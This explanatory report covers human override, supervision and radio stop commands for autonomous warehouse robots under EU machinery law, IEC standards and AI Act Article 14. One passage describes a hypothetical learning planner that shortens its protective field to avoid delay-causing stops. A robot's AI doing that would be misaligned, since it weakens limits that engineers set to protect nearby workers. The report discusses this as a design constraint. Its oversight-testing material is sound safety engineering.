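An override is a human command that takes precedence over what the robot's automatic functions would otherwise do. Suppose the planner has chosen a route through an aisle where somebody has just spilled oil. A supervisor who sends the robot to a refuge instead overrides the planner. People could also deal with the spill in other ways:

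- They can interrupt the robot until someone has cleaned the floor, after which it continues with the same plan.
- They can correct the map by marking the aisle as closed, so that the planner finds another route by itself.
- They can require approval in advance, so that the robot waits at the aisle until a person accepts the route.
- They can take manual control and steer the robot round the oil.

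The categories overlap, since a pause also overrides the planner while it lasts. In the EU, map corrections probably have to go through the fleet software, because they are not among the few orders the supervisory function may accept.

Sharma and Pursiainen mainly distinguish between override, where the system acts by itself and a person may step in, and approval, where it can't act until a person agrees. The difference matters most when nobody responds, because a robot under override keeps driving while one that needs approval stands still. Approval therefore suits a restart after a possible contact, but it is too slow for routine work. A fleet of 40 robots making 300 runs a day each would need 12,000 approvals a day, or about 33 hours of work at ten seconds per approval.

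Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, unlike an emergency stop, which ends the process. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car may halt it while small children pass, briefly steer it by hand, or make it turn back earlier than usual to spare the ground around a tree. Each change ends automatically after a set time or event, so the driver does not have to remember to switch back.

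On an AMR, orders should expire automatically only if they let the robot do more than usual, such as temporarily enter a closed aisle. An order that holds the robot still should last until a person releases it, since an automatic restart can be fatal, as one was in Washington State.

### The order of precedence

A stop command from any source in the table should override a movement order from any other source. The lower rows apply when people or software give conflicting movement orders.

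| Source of the command | What it prevails over | Legal requirement or design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Everything else, in every operating mode | Legal requirement for the lifting deck, with narrow exceptions. Fitting one for travel is a design choice, but no operating mode may then override it |
| Protective stop | Any order to move, including the supervisor's | Legal requirement, except in a special hand-control mode with the device switched off |
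| Local operator with a hand control | Movement orders from the supervisor, fleet software and planner | The law requires one control position to exclude the others. That the local one wins is a design choice |
| Remote supervisor | Fleet software and planner | Design choice, within the few orders the law permits |
| Fleet software | The planner's choice of destination | Design choice |
| AI planner | None of the above | Design choice |

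The European Union's stop-before-start rule, in section 1.2.4 of Annex III, does not cover travel. The useful rule for driving is in section 1.2.1, which requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once the stop command has been given. The example robot takes 1.1 s to stop. If its software always followed the latest message, a new job from the fleet manager during that time would cancel the stop, which section 1.2.1 forbids. Section 1.2.3 covers when the robot may start again.

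Section 1.2.2 requires that using one control position prevent the use of the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. So while a technician drives the robot with a hand control, the supervisor's start button must have no effect, but the stop button must still work. Section 1.2.5 adds that the selected operating mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop. This also blocks commands from the fleet software, which can hardly be called a "control position" under section 1.2.2.

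The law doesn't specify which control position should prevail. There is a strong case for giving priority to the local position, because the person beside the robot can look under it and is the most likely to have a hand there. But a technician may walk away with the hand control in a pocket. The robot should then stay stopped until somebody has checked it, and control should not pass automatically to the supervisor.

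The robot's own safety functions also take priority over the supervisor, because section 3.3 requires the control system to perform them whatever remote order arrives. The robot therefore moves on a remote order to start only if the safety controller also permits it. A human command can override the AI planner but not the robot's safety functions, even one as simple as a scanner.

Section 3.2.4 fits poorly with this order of precedence because its conditions, a view of the area and working protective devices, apply to the supervisor's stop command as well as to commands to move. Read literally, this means a broken camera would disable the remote stop button. That can hardly be the purpose, because section 1.2.1 requires manual stopping to be unimpeded. The safer interpretation is that the conditions apply only to starting and moving. A manufacturer can avoid the conflict by making the robot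 stop automatically when the view or a protective device fails.

### Correcting a robot that learns

Some robots keep learning in service, for instance by adjusting their routes based on past delays. An override changes such a robot's current action but may not prevent it from repeating the mistake. For control systems with fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, section 1.2.1 therefore requires that people can correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety. The robot must also stay within its defined task and movement space, whatever it has learned.

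The section doesn't define "correct". Retraining a model can take days, so it can't be the only way to correct a robot that starts taking corners too tightly during a night shift. A manufacturer could keep the last approved version of the model on the robot so that staff can return to it. Switching off the learned function and using the fallback mode would be quicker still. Both methods require an authorised person to be available when the problem occurs.

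Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. For example, a planner may learn that one aisle is usually congested at noon, but it may not learn to shorten the protective field to reduce stops that delay deliveries.

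The same limit applies to a shift leader who is annoyed by the stops. If the shift leader cut the example robot's protective field from 2.66 m to 1.5 m, the robot would still be moving at almost 0.9 m/s when it met a person walking towards it. A 1.5 m field is long enough only if the robot travels at 0.9 m/s or less. The manufacturer could offer that combination as a second approved setting. Staff could then choose between fast travel with a long field and slow travel with a short one, without being able to make the robot unsafe.

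#### Records of interventions

Section 1.2.1 sets two retention periods. For all control systems, a log of data on interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine was sold or put into service must be kept for five years after the upload. For self-evolving systems, data on how software-based safety systems reached their safety-related decisions must also be kept for one year after collection.

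Both records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither provision clearly requires a record of who overrode the robot. "Intervention" might include a supervisor's order, but it more likely means only interference with hardware or software, because section 1.1.9 uses the word that way and the five-year rule mentions it together with software uploads. The one-year rule might require a record of the scanner's decision to stop but not of the worker's decision to continue, and it may not apply to a detector that the manufacturer froze before sale.

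A manufacturer who wants to learn from overrides should also log the command, the control position it came from, the state of the protective devices, what the person's screen showed at the time, and when the override ended. Otherwise, an investigator can see that the robot restarted but not whether the person could have known that it shouldn't.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, does not apply directly to machinery, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the delegated acts due by August 2028 to reflect it. Two provisions of Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, concern override. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to "disregard, override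 or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The "system" in these provisions is the AI system, which on an AMR may be only the person detector. Switching off the detector would halt the AI system but not the robot, and if the robot kept driving, people in the aisle would lose their protection. A useful stop procedure therefore has to stop the robot too, or put it into a fallback mode that does not need the detector. Article 14 does not require a latch or a single action, so an ordinary pause button might satisfy it without being an emergency stop.

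The power to disregard an output is harder to apply to a safety function. Overriding the detector stops the robot if the detector has reported a clear aisle, but if it has reported a person, overriding it sends the robot towards somebody who may be there. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, and these powers are granted only "as appropriate and proportionate". A design fits that aim if it lets the supervisor stop the robot at any time but override a report of a person only after someone has checked on site. Whether the design also satisfies the words "in any particular situation" will depend on how the delegated acts are written. The manufacturer can argue that people remain free not to use the detector, because a technician can still move the robot by hand under the strict conditions of section 1.2.5.

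### Observability and transfer of control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllable AI, covers observability and transfer of control, which both bear directly on override. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from this and related ISO work that more autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its outputs. A screen that shows only "stopped" fails this test, because the supervisor can't tell whether a person is in the protective field, someone has pressed the emergency stop or the robot has lost its position. Each cause needs a different response. The robot should also report which source controls it, since a supervisor who doesn't know that a technician has taken over may think the start button is broken.

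Transfer of control needs a defined moment before which one party is responsible for the movement and after which the other is. On an AMR, a cautious handover could run as follows:

1. The technician requests control, and the robot stops.
2. The robot locks out movement orders from the supervisor and the fleet software, but still accepts their stops.
3. The technician confirms the takeover on the hand control.
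4. The hand control takes effect. Without the confirmation, the robot stays where it is.

Stopping the robot before a handover takes a few seconds. If it kept moving and each party believed for two seconds that the other was in control, it would travel 3 m at full speed with nobody guiding it. The handover back to automatic operation needs the same care, including a check that the technician has moved away.

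### Does more override mean more safety?

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people must be able to reject or change AI outputs in crucial decisions, especially those about life and safety. They hold that a design that lets algorithms overrule human adjustments undermines meaningful human control. The concept of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a human veto stops the machine from doing harm.

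The same is true of the hypothetical case in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes and the driver brakes just in time. In this case the driver brakes when the machine fails to, but a person can also override a stop that the machine was right to make.

#### A worker cancels a correct stop

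Suppose a robot has stopped beside a stack of crates. A worker is kneeling behind them, and the robot's scanner has detected his leg. A colleague who is waiting for the parts sees nobody and presses "continue". If the button overrides the scanner, the robot drives into the kneeling worker. The robot stays where it is if the button only confirms that the colleague is ready and the scanner must also report a clear field.

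The worker's mistake is an understandable one, because most stops on a busy site have a trivial cause. How often people make such mistakes determines whether an override helps. Let e be the share of the robot's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that people correct, and w the share of right decisions that people wrongly overturn. The share of wrong decisions after human intervention is

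e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·w

Override reduces errors only if w is less than c·e/(1 − e), where e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that people correct, and w is the share of right decisions that people overturn. If 2% of decisions are wrong and people correct 90% of these, override increases errors when people overturn more than about 1.8% of the right decisions. If they overturn 5%, the total error rate rises from 2% to 5.1%. In the harbour-scene test of a vision-language model by Christensen and colleagues, 32% of decisions were wrong. At that error rate and the same 90% correction rate, people could overturn up to 42% of the right decisions before they did more harm than good. Override is therefore most valuable when the system is poor, and people have to be more careful as the system improves.

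The formula treats all errors alike, although missing a person is much worse than stopping for a shadow. This is the main argument for making override easy in one direction only. If people can add stops but can't cancel protective ones, a wrong override delays the robot, while a correct one may prevent a collision. The share of people whom the robot misses falls from e to e·(1 − c), however often the staff stop it needlessly.

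Liu and Xu's principle does not have to conflict with such a design. They also want people to set a system's goals and to understand the system before they intervene. The safety controller's limits are a human decision too, made by engineers who had time to calculate. When the controller blocks a movement, that decision takes priority over a hurried one. The engineers may have misjudged this particular hall, so a site still needs a slow, supervised way to move a robot with a protective device switched off.

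Extra stops also carry risk. If somebody presses the emergency stop while a robot is halfway through a fire exit, the latched stop keeps it in the doorway. The law still gives the stop precedence, rightly, because people can usually undo a needless stop but not a collision, and the person at the button may have seen something that nobody else has.

#### Two people give contrary orders

Suppose a technician stops a robot to pull a strip of plastic from its wheel. A supervisor at a desk 80 m away sees an idle robot and a late delivery, and clicks "start". Both are acting sensibly on what they know, but if the robot obeys the latest command, the wheel will turn while the technician's fingers are next to it.

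The rules of precedence help more here than additional powers would. The technician's stop prevails over the supervisor's start, and the start order has no effect if the robot is in manual mode. Section 1.2.3 also requires additional devices where several start controls would let operators endanger each other. The robot should store each stop separately, so that when the supervisor releases one stop, the technician's stays in force. For longer work, the technician should isolate the robot from its energy supply and lock the isolator, because the rules of precedence don't protect against a fault in the software that applies them.

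Two supervisors may give conflicting movement orders, which rules about stopping don't resolve. If one sends the robot to the north refuge and the other to the south one, it may turn back and forth in the aisle. The simplest solution is to let one supervisor hold control at a time and require an explicit handover, while everyone keeps the power to stop the robot.

#### A person accepts a wrong recommendation

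After a stop, the supervisor's screen may show the message "Person has left the area. Continue?" with a confidence of 97%. If the person has only crouched down and the supervisor agrees, requiring human approval before the robot continues has not corrected the AI's error.

Article 14 calls this tendency to rely too much on a system's output "automation bias", and requires the people who oversee the system to remain aware of this bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much. If 98% of the recommendations are right, a supervisor who accepts all of them without looking is also right 98% of the time, and has no obvious reason to change. Herrmann also warns that people who distrust a reliable system waste effort checking it, and the combined performance of people and machine gets worse.

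To catch such an error, the supervisor needs independent evidence, such as a second camera angle or the raw scanner points. The interface could also withhold its recommendation until the supervisor has indicated whether anyone is visible. This takes longer, so it suits restarts after an unexplained stop but not every pause at a lift.

### Testing how well people intervene

Checking that a robot has a stop button is much easier than establishing whether the supervisor will press it at the right time. A 2025 position paper by Langer and colleagues compares two ways of testing human oversight. A checklist would turn Article 14 into items such as whether staff are trained, whether they know about automation bias and whether a stop button exists. An empirical test would have staff monitor the AI system for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and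 override correctly. It could also compare different interface or job designs.

Checklists take little effort, but a site could tick every item and still rely on the worker who cancelled the correct stop. Empirical tests measure directly whether oversight works, but they need time and expertise, and their results may not carry over to another site. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could always justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible.

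The paper contains no experiment, so it gives no basis for estimating how large such a test would have to be. If an AMR supervisor receives 12 recommendations an hour and one in 1,000 is wrong, collecting 30 naturally occurring errors would take roughly 2,500 hours. A tester would therefore insert wrong recommendations deliberately, in a simulator or with the robot's motors locked.

If supervisors caught all 30 wrong recommendations, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10%. To compare two screen designs, one where supervisors catch 70% of errors and one where they catch 85%, the tester would need about 120 wrong recommendations per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test must also include correct recommendations. To show that supervisors overturn fewer than 1.8% of these, the tester would need about 170 with none overturned.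 Frequent errors keep supervisors alert, so a test with many inserted errors probably overstates how well they perform on an ordinary night shift.

Interventions are easier to judge in an AMR test than in many other uses of AI, because the tester can use a dummy and a tape measure to establish whether somebody was standing in front of the robot. Langer and colleagues point out that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed correct answer against which to judge an intervention.

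The test should also measure how long the supervisor needs to take over. If this took 20 s, as it can on inland vessels, the example robot would travel 30 m at full speed. That figure may be too pessimistic for a supervisor who only has to press "stop". But even if the supervisor made the correct decision after two seconds, the robot would already have travelled 3 m, so the supervisor cannot replace the scanner.

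## Remote commands over a radio link

A supervisor's stop order can protect people only once it reaches the robot. Like the fleet software's pause command, it passes through a server and a radio access point, and either can lose or delay it.

The obvious design sends a "stop" message only when somebody presses the button. If that message is lost, the robot receives nothing, just as it would if nobody had pressed the button, and it keeps driving.

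### Making silence mean stop

With permission messages, the control station instead keeps sending "still permitted to move", for instance ten times a second, for as long as the robot may move. Pressing the stop button ends these messages, and the robot brakes if it receives no valid one within a set time, the link timeout. It therefore also stops if a flat battery, a broken antenna or a crashed server interrupts the messages. In Negri's radio-interference scenario, the robot could not detect that an emergency-stop command was missing. With permission messages, the same interference would make it brake after the link timeout.

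IEC 62745, the standard for controlling machines without cables (IEC, 2017), calls a stop passive if missing messages cause it and active if a transmitted stop command causes it. An active stop is quicker because the robot doesn't have to wait for the timeout. If the command takes 50 ms to arrive, the example robot travels 7.5 cm in that time, compared with 75 cm during a 0.5 s timeout. A good control station therefore sends the stop command and then stops transmitting, so that the timeout stops the robot if the command is lost.

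The permission messages have to come from the part of the control station that reads the button. If a separate program sends them, it may keep sending them after the program that reads the button has crashed, and the robot will keep moving with nobody able to stop it.

Lost messages within a machine can also trigger a stop. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle whose central watchdog stops all the drive modules if an expected message is missing. Each drive module also stops by itself if it no longer receives commands from the main module. A certified wireless emergency stop removes the drive torque through a second, independent system.

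### Why acknowledgement is not enough

In another common approach, the robot acknowledges each command, and the sender repeats the command until the acknowledgement arrives. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that three attempts in a row all fail is one in a million.

But radio failures are often not independent. If a rack blocks the signal for two seconds, every attempt in that time fails, and the robot travels 3 m before it receives the order. The supervisor can tell from the missing acknowledgement that something is wrong and call someone on site, but the robot is still moving. With permission messages and a 0.5 s timeout, it would have started braking after 0.75 m.

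A missing acknowledgement is also ambiguous, because either the command or the acknowledgement may have been lost. Repeating "stop" does no harm, but repeating "advance 2 m" may send the robot 4 m unless it recognises the second message as a copy. Acknowledgements are useful alongside permission messages but can't replace them.

### Safety checks at both ends

A permission message is only useful if the robot can tell a valid one from a damaged, old or misdirected one. IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021), which covers safety communication over industrial networks, lists the errors that can occur and the checks against them. The table adds examples for an AMR.

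| Error | Example | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference changes "stop" into "go" | Checksum, a number calculated from the content and recalculated on arrival |
| Repetition or wrong order | An old "go" arrives again after a stop | Sequence number |
| Loss | No message arrives | Time limit on the robot |
| Delay | A permission waits two seconds in an access point | Time stamp |
| Wrong sender or receiver | Robot 12 receives a permission meant for robot 21 | Identity of both devices |

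Gradual delay is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the control station sends a message every 100 ms, but a congested network delivers one only every 110 ms. The messages arrive in order, and the gaps between them stay well below 0.5 s. After a minute, though, each message is about 5.5 s old when it arrives, and the robot would travel another 8 m before a stop command in the same queue reached it. A time stamp reveals the delay if the station's and robot's clocks agree. Alternatively, the robot can send a number and time how long the control station takes to return it, which requires only the robot's own clock.

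Because the devices at each end make these checks, the network between them can use standard access points and switches that have no safety approval. Engineers call such a network a black channel because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works inside. If the network performs badly, the robot stops more often, but it should not accept a bad message. The end devices do need safety approval because, as IEC points out, adding a safety protocol to a standard device does not make it a safety device. On an AMR, the checks therefore belong in the safety controller, not the navigation computer.

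No checksum catches every error, so IEC 62745 limits how many may go undetected. One option is to keep the chance of accepting a damaged message below 1 in 100 million, assuming that interference flips one bit in a thousand. For safety functions, the rate of undetected errors must also be less than 1% of the function's permitted rate of dangerous failures.

If the stop function may fail dangerously once in a million hours, the limit for undetected errors is one in 100 million hours. At ten messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, no more than about three messages in ten trillion may contain an undetected error. If 40 robots listen to the same transmitter, the limit is 40 times stricter. The 2024 amendment to IEC 61784-3 also considers single faults that damage several neighbouring bits, as a burst of radio interference can.

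### Choosing the timeout

If the example robot starts braking 0.5 s after the last valid message, it travels 0.75 m before braking and 0.75 m while braking, for a total of 1.5 m. The 0.5 s must include the onboard reaction time of 0.1 s. If the reaction time is added to the 0.5 s instead, the total is 1.65 m.

The age of the last message also affects when the robot starts braking. If the control station sends a permission just before somebody presses the button, a robot that accepts permissions up to 0.2 s old may still accept it 0.2 s later. The robot then starts braking up to 0.7 s after the press and travels 1.8 m.

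A shorter timeout reduces these distances but causes more needless stops. The next table assumes ten messages a second and a loss rate of 1%. The third column treats each loss as independent. In the last column, the overall loss rate is the same, but a message has a 50% chance of being lost if the previous one was lost.

| Timeout | Distance from last valid message | Needless stops, independent losses | Needless stops, clustered losses |
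|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.90 m | 360 an hour | 180 an hour |
| 0.2 s | 1.05 m | 3.6 an hour | 90 an hour |
| 0.3 s | 1.20 m | One in 28 hours | 45 an hour |
| 0.5 s | 1.50 m | One in 32 years | 11 an hour |

The average loss rate is a poor predictor of how a robot will behave. With a timeout of 0.5 s, 1% loss could cause one needless stop in the robot's lifetime if the losses are isolated, or one every five minutes if they are clustered. Reducing needless stops to one a day in the clustered case would require a timeout of about 1.3 s and a stopping distance of 2.7 m. Improving the radio coverage is usually better. Sending messages more often helps with isolated losses, but not with a dead spot that the robot takes a second to cross.

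Timeouts vary widely in practice. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical values below 30 ms for portable control panels on industrial machines. *HALO* (2025) describes an autonomous racing car that stops gradually after 10 s without a signal from its base station, a delay long enough for it to drive through gaps in radio coverage. An AMR moving at 1.5 m/s with that timeout would travel 15 m before braking, which is hard to justify if people rely on the radio link to stop it.

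### What recent measurements show

Independent measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this problem, mostly on machines other than AMRs. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports the most direct test of a lost link. The researchers tested four faults three times each: switching off the access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the wired connection behind it and stopping the safety controller. The humanoid came to a balanced standstill within 0.5–1.3 s in all 12 trials.

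That shows the principle works on a real machine, though with 12 trials the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. The researchers left the rate of needless stops and the tolerance for lost messages to a later study.

*Athena* (2026) reports a larger test, in which the radio emergency stop of a tracked rescue robot switched its stop signal 1,000 times in each of five settings. The distances ranged from 3 to 12 m, and the settings included transmission through a glass door and a building wall. The device worked reliably in all five. The researchers judged that in normal conditions the delay was similar to a human reaction time, and in the worst case up to twice as long.

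If all 5,000 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate is probably below 0.06% under those conditions. But the team timed how quickly power returned after a release, and assumed that a stop signal takes equally long to transmit. The figures also exclude the 300 ms that the robot waits without receiving messages before it cuts the power, and 12 m is a short distance in a warehouse.

Movement itself is a problem for Wi-Fi. Chiavassa, Scanzio and Cena (2025), in *Wi-Fi Rate Adaptation for Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments*, identify transmission rate as a major influence on whether a message arrives. A fast rate needs a good signal. A robot that drives behind a rack may keep using a rate that is now too fast for its signal, so several messages in a row can fail, as in the clustered column of the table. *On the Suitability of Wi-Fi for Interconnecting Moving Equipment in Industrial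 Environments* (2025), by the same team, examines delay and energy use together, but in simulation.

A buyer who plans to use private 5G has to test the robot's own modem on the site's own network. *Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells* (2026) reports that an external 5G modem worked perfectly in every set-up, but the modem built into a mobile sensor platform did not work well with some of the networks. Performance met expectations only with particular pairings of network and device.

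*Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot in Industrial Subterranean Mines* (2026) reports a trial in a working Swedish mine, in which an on-site computer controlled a flying robot over 5G. Traffic to the robot averaged only 0.1 Mbit/s. Commands need so little capacity that a high advertised data rate is almost no evidence that a stop command will arrive in time.

No independent measurement of a Bluetooth stop device appears to have been published in these two years. Manufacturers' figures for delay and range remain unverified until someone checks them on site. The most useful test is to drive the robot along all its routes during a busy shift and record the longest gaps between valid messages as well as the average message loss.

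### IEC 62745 and wireless emergency-stop devices

The 2017 edition of IEC 62745 is still current. It covers links between an operator's control station and a machine, but excludes radio links between other parts of a machine. A technician's hand control and a portable stop button clearly fall within its scope. A supervisor's on-screen stop button plausibly does too, but a fleet manager that sends out jobs automatically does not.

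The standard requires an automatic stop when the system detects a safety-related fault, when transmission ceases, or when no valid message arrives within a time the manufacturer declares. The risk assessment determines this time, but IEC recommends no more than 0.5 s. The example robot's 1.5 m therefore corresponds to the longest recommended time.

Other requirements concern reliability and restarting:

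- Safety-related stop functions need at least performance level c, and no single fault may disable them.
- When the link returns, the machine must not resume a hazardous movement until somebody takes a deliberate action, such as releasing the control and pressing it again.
- Before it accepts such a command, it must receive a neutral message, one that maintains the link without ordering any movement. A joystick that is still pushed forward when the link returns therefore has no effect.
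- After a latched stop, a person must reset every control station that triggered it. Restoring the power does not count as a reset.

Someone who triggers a reset from a portable device may be unable to see the danger zone, for example because they have walked round a corner. IEC suggests considering an additional fixed reset button where people can see that the danger zone is clear.

IEC 62745 also distinguishes an emergency stop from a "general safe stop". Both stop the machine and latch, but the general safe stop has to work only while the wireless system is in control. Its button may be red but must not have the yellow background of an emergency stop, because someone in danger may grab the nearest red-and-yellow button, and a portable one might be switched off or linked to another robot. If several control stations share a machine, switching one off must therefore trigger an automatic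 stop.

IEC (2025) circulated a draft second edition for a vote that closed in February 2026, and the European version is scheduled for June 2027. The draft notes that a portable emergency stop should not be a machine's only one. It also accepts industrial wireless networks that follow the IEC 61784 series as a way to meet the data transmission requirements, which would make it easier to use the two standards together.

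### The legal duties when the link fails

Section 3.3.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately in four situations:

1. The driver loses control.
2. The machine receives a stop signal.
3. The machine detects a fault in a safety-related part of the system.
4. The machine detects no validation signal within a specified time.

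The fourth makes the permission message a legal requirement. The section doesn't specify a time, so manufacturers are likely to use the 0.5 s in IEC 62745.

Two general rules also apply to wireless control. A failed or faulty connection must not lead to a hazardous situation (section 1.2.1), and neither must any interruption, return or fluctuation of the network connection (section 1.2.6). A lost link must not cancel a stop command that the robot has already received, and the protective devices must remain fully effective or trigger a stop. The robot's parameters also must not change in an uncontrolled and dangerous way, as could happen if it received a new top speed but not the longer protective field that goes with it.

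Both general rules apply to a robot that a person supervises but does not steer. The four events probably don't, because they concern remote-controlled machinery and the first mentions a driver. They do apply as soon as a technician takes over with a radio hand control. The same robot may therefore need to stop immediately if it loses the link under remote control, but respond more flexibly if it loses the link in autonomous mode.

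#### May a supervised robot drive on?

The general rules alone would often allow a robot with all its safety functions on board to finish its trip after losing the radio link. The stricter Section 3.2.4 requires that an autonomous machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is not active, but does not specify whether a lost link makes that function inactive.

On a strict reading, losing the link makes the supervisory function inactive, and the robot has to stop at once. But section 3.1.1 defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance, which suggests that it can remain active through short gaps. This reading is reasonable for a gap of a few seconds. It is hard to defend once the link has been down for minutes, because nobody receives any alert the robot raises in that time.

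Stopping at once can also create a hazard, for instance if the robot is halfway through a fire exit. At 0.3 m/s, it would need 5 s to travel the 1.5 m that clears the doorway. A manufacturer can argue that section 1.2.6 supports this short movement, since the loss of a connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Until official guidance settles the point, a cautious design would let the robot continue only under these conditions:

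- Its onboard devices perform every safety function the movement needs. If a fixed camera watches a blind crossing and reports by radio, the robot has to stop before the crossing.
- Nobody relies on the lost link for an emergency stop. If the wall buttons reach the robot by the same radio, it has to stop.
- It was driving autonomously, and not under remote steering or on a supervisor's order to reposition.
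- The movement has a fixed limit in time and distance and ends where the robot may wait.

Losing only the connection to the fleet manager is less serious. If the supervisor's connection still works, section 3.2.4 doesn't prohibit the robot from driving to a refuge. But many sites send both kinds of traffic over the same radio, so one fault cuts both connections.

### Forged and blocked commands

The checks against accidental errors offer little protection against an attacker, who can calculate a correct checksum for a false message. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, and section 3.3 requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to its intended control units. IEC 61784-3 refers to the IEC 62443 series for security requirements and sets none itself.

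The robot has to use cryptography to verify who sent each message and that the message is new, so that a recorded permission cannot be reused later. A message that fails either check must not restart the timeout. Only authorised staff should be able to pair a control station with a robot. The draft second edition of IEC 62745 adds a clause on cybersecurity and defines levels of protection against jamming and replayed messages.

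Cryptography takes time and makes messages longer. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) warns that this overhead might exceed the time limits of safety protocols and describes a testbed for measuring the effect over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 and private 5G. An extra 10 ms would matter little to an AMR with a 0.5 s timeout, but it would use up a third of a 30 ms limit.

No message format can get a command through a blocked radio channel. If robots move only while they receive permission messages, blocking the channel stops them. An attacker can then halt deliveries but can't keep a robot moving by suppressing a stop command. Some robots may stop in doorways, so staff need a way to move them without the radio, such as a wired hand control or a mechanical brake release.

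## The supervisor: duties, information and number of robots

Even with a good radio link, a supervisor can't send a robot the order it needs until somebody notices the problem. Suppose one of 40 robots stops across a fire exit at three in the morning, while the supervisor is at a desk doing other work. How long the exit stays blocked depends on what the alert contains, whether anyone is there to read it, and how many other robots are waiting for help.

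### Section 3.2.4, clause by clause

The main legal text is section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Belingard and Boy's line-by-line comparison of the Regulation with the old Directive (2023, in *Machinery*) shows no counterpart to this section, so manufacturers have no earlier wording to guide them. The section regulates the equipment but sets no rules for the supervisor's conduct and no limit on the number of robots, which leaves staffing mainly to the company that runs the site.

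#### "Where relevant"

The Regulation requires a supervisory function for autonomous machines only "where relevant". It does not explain when that is, and published interpretations differ. CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery manufacturers, describes "the possibility to have a supervisor", which sounds optional. De Koning (2025) reads the Regulation as making the function mandatory in high-risk machinery in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, a summary of her doctoral research on off-road machines. The Regulation's Section 3.2.4 does not mention high-risk machinery.

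The phrase seems to refer to the risk assessment. On that reading, the function is relevant if the robot can get into a situation that it cannot resolve safely by itself. A robot in a fenced store where it can stand anywhere without harm might not need a supervisor, but an AMR that passes fire exits and forklift routes almost certainly does. The phrase can hardly mean "wherever the machine has an autonomous mode", because it would then add nothing to a sentence that already covers only autonomous machines.

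Without the function, another duty applies. Under section 1.7.1.2, unsupervised machinery must give a sound or light signal if a fault in its operation could endanger people.

#### The permitted orders

The supervisory function may "only" allow the supervisor to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor's screen therefore must not include a button that raises the speed limit or shortens the protective field. CEMA describes the start order more narrowly, as restarting the machine in autonomous mode. That fits the rest of the section, since a supervisor who then steered the robot would look like a driver. All three orders depend on the supervisor's view of the area.

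Answers to a robot's prompts are harder to classify. Suppose a robot stops in front of a hanging strip of plastic and sends the supervisor a picture with the message "Confirm that the way is clear". The supervisor's "yes" sets the robot moving, so the manufacturer should treat it as a start order, subject to all the same conditions. If the answer only labels the object for later training and the robot stays where it is, the supervisor has not given an order.

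#### The information

While the function is active, the information from the robot must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning. For an AMR, that includes its operating mode, speed and route, the state of its load, and whether it is standing somewhere safe. The screen should also show the exits and forklift routes marked on the site map, because the supervisor can't tell from coordinates alone that a robot is blocking an exit.

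Information that was correct when the robot sent it can become inaccurate. The example robot can be 15 m away from the position it reported ten seconds earlier. The screen should therefore show how old the data is and make it obvious when updates have stopped.

Section 1.7.1.1 limits how much the screen can show, because the information must not overload the operator. Six values for each of 40 robots would give the supervisor 240 changing values to follow. A manufacturer can satisfy both sections with a screen that displays only the robots that need attention and opens the complete view of any robot on request.

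#### The alerts

The information must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, "present or impending", that require intervention. A manufacturer can therefore leave out routine stops that need no intervention, such as a robot waiting for a pedestrian to pass. Warning of impending situations requires some prediction, for instance that the battery will run out on a ramp in five minutes.

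Unforeseen situations are the hardest to alert the supervisor to, because a robot can raise an alert only about something its monitors detect. If its person detector mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, it raises no alert. Monitoring for general symptoms, such as a lack of progress or unexpected resistance at the wheels, helps. But no manufacturer can guarantee an alert for every unforeseen situation, so the absence of alerts does not prove that all the robots are safe.

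### A function that is on and a person who is watching

The section ends by requiring that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. The definition in section 3.1.1 calls the surveillance "non permanent", although this requirement and the duty to provide a complete view could together suggest that somebody has to watch every robot all the time.

"Active" and "non permanent" do not conflict if "active" describes the equipment and "non permanent" describes the supervisor's attention. The function is active when it is switched on, connected, and able to deliver alerts and accept orders, even if the supervisor is doing something else.

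| Supervisory function | Supervisor | May the robot operate? |
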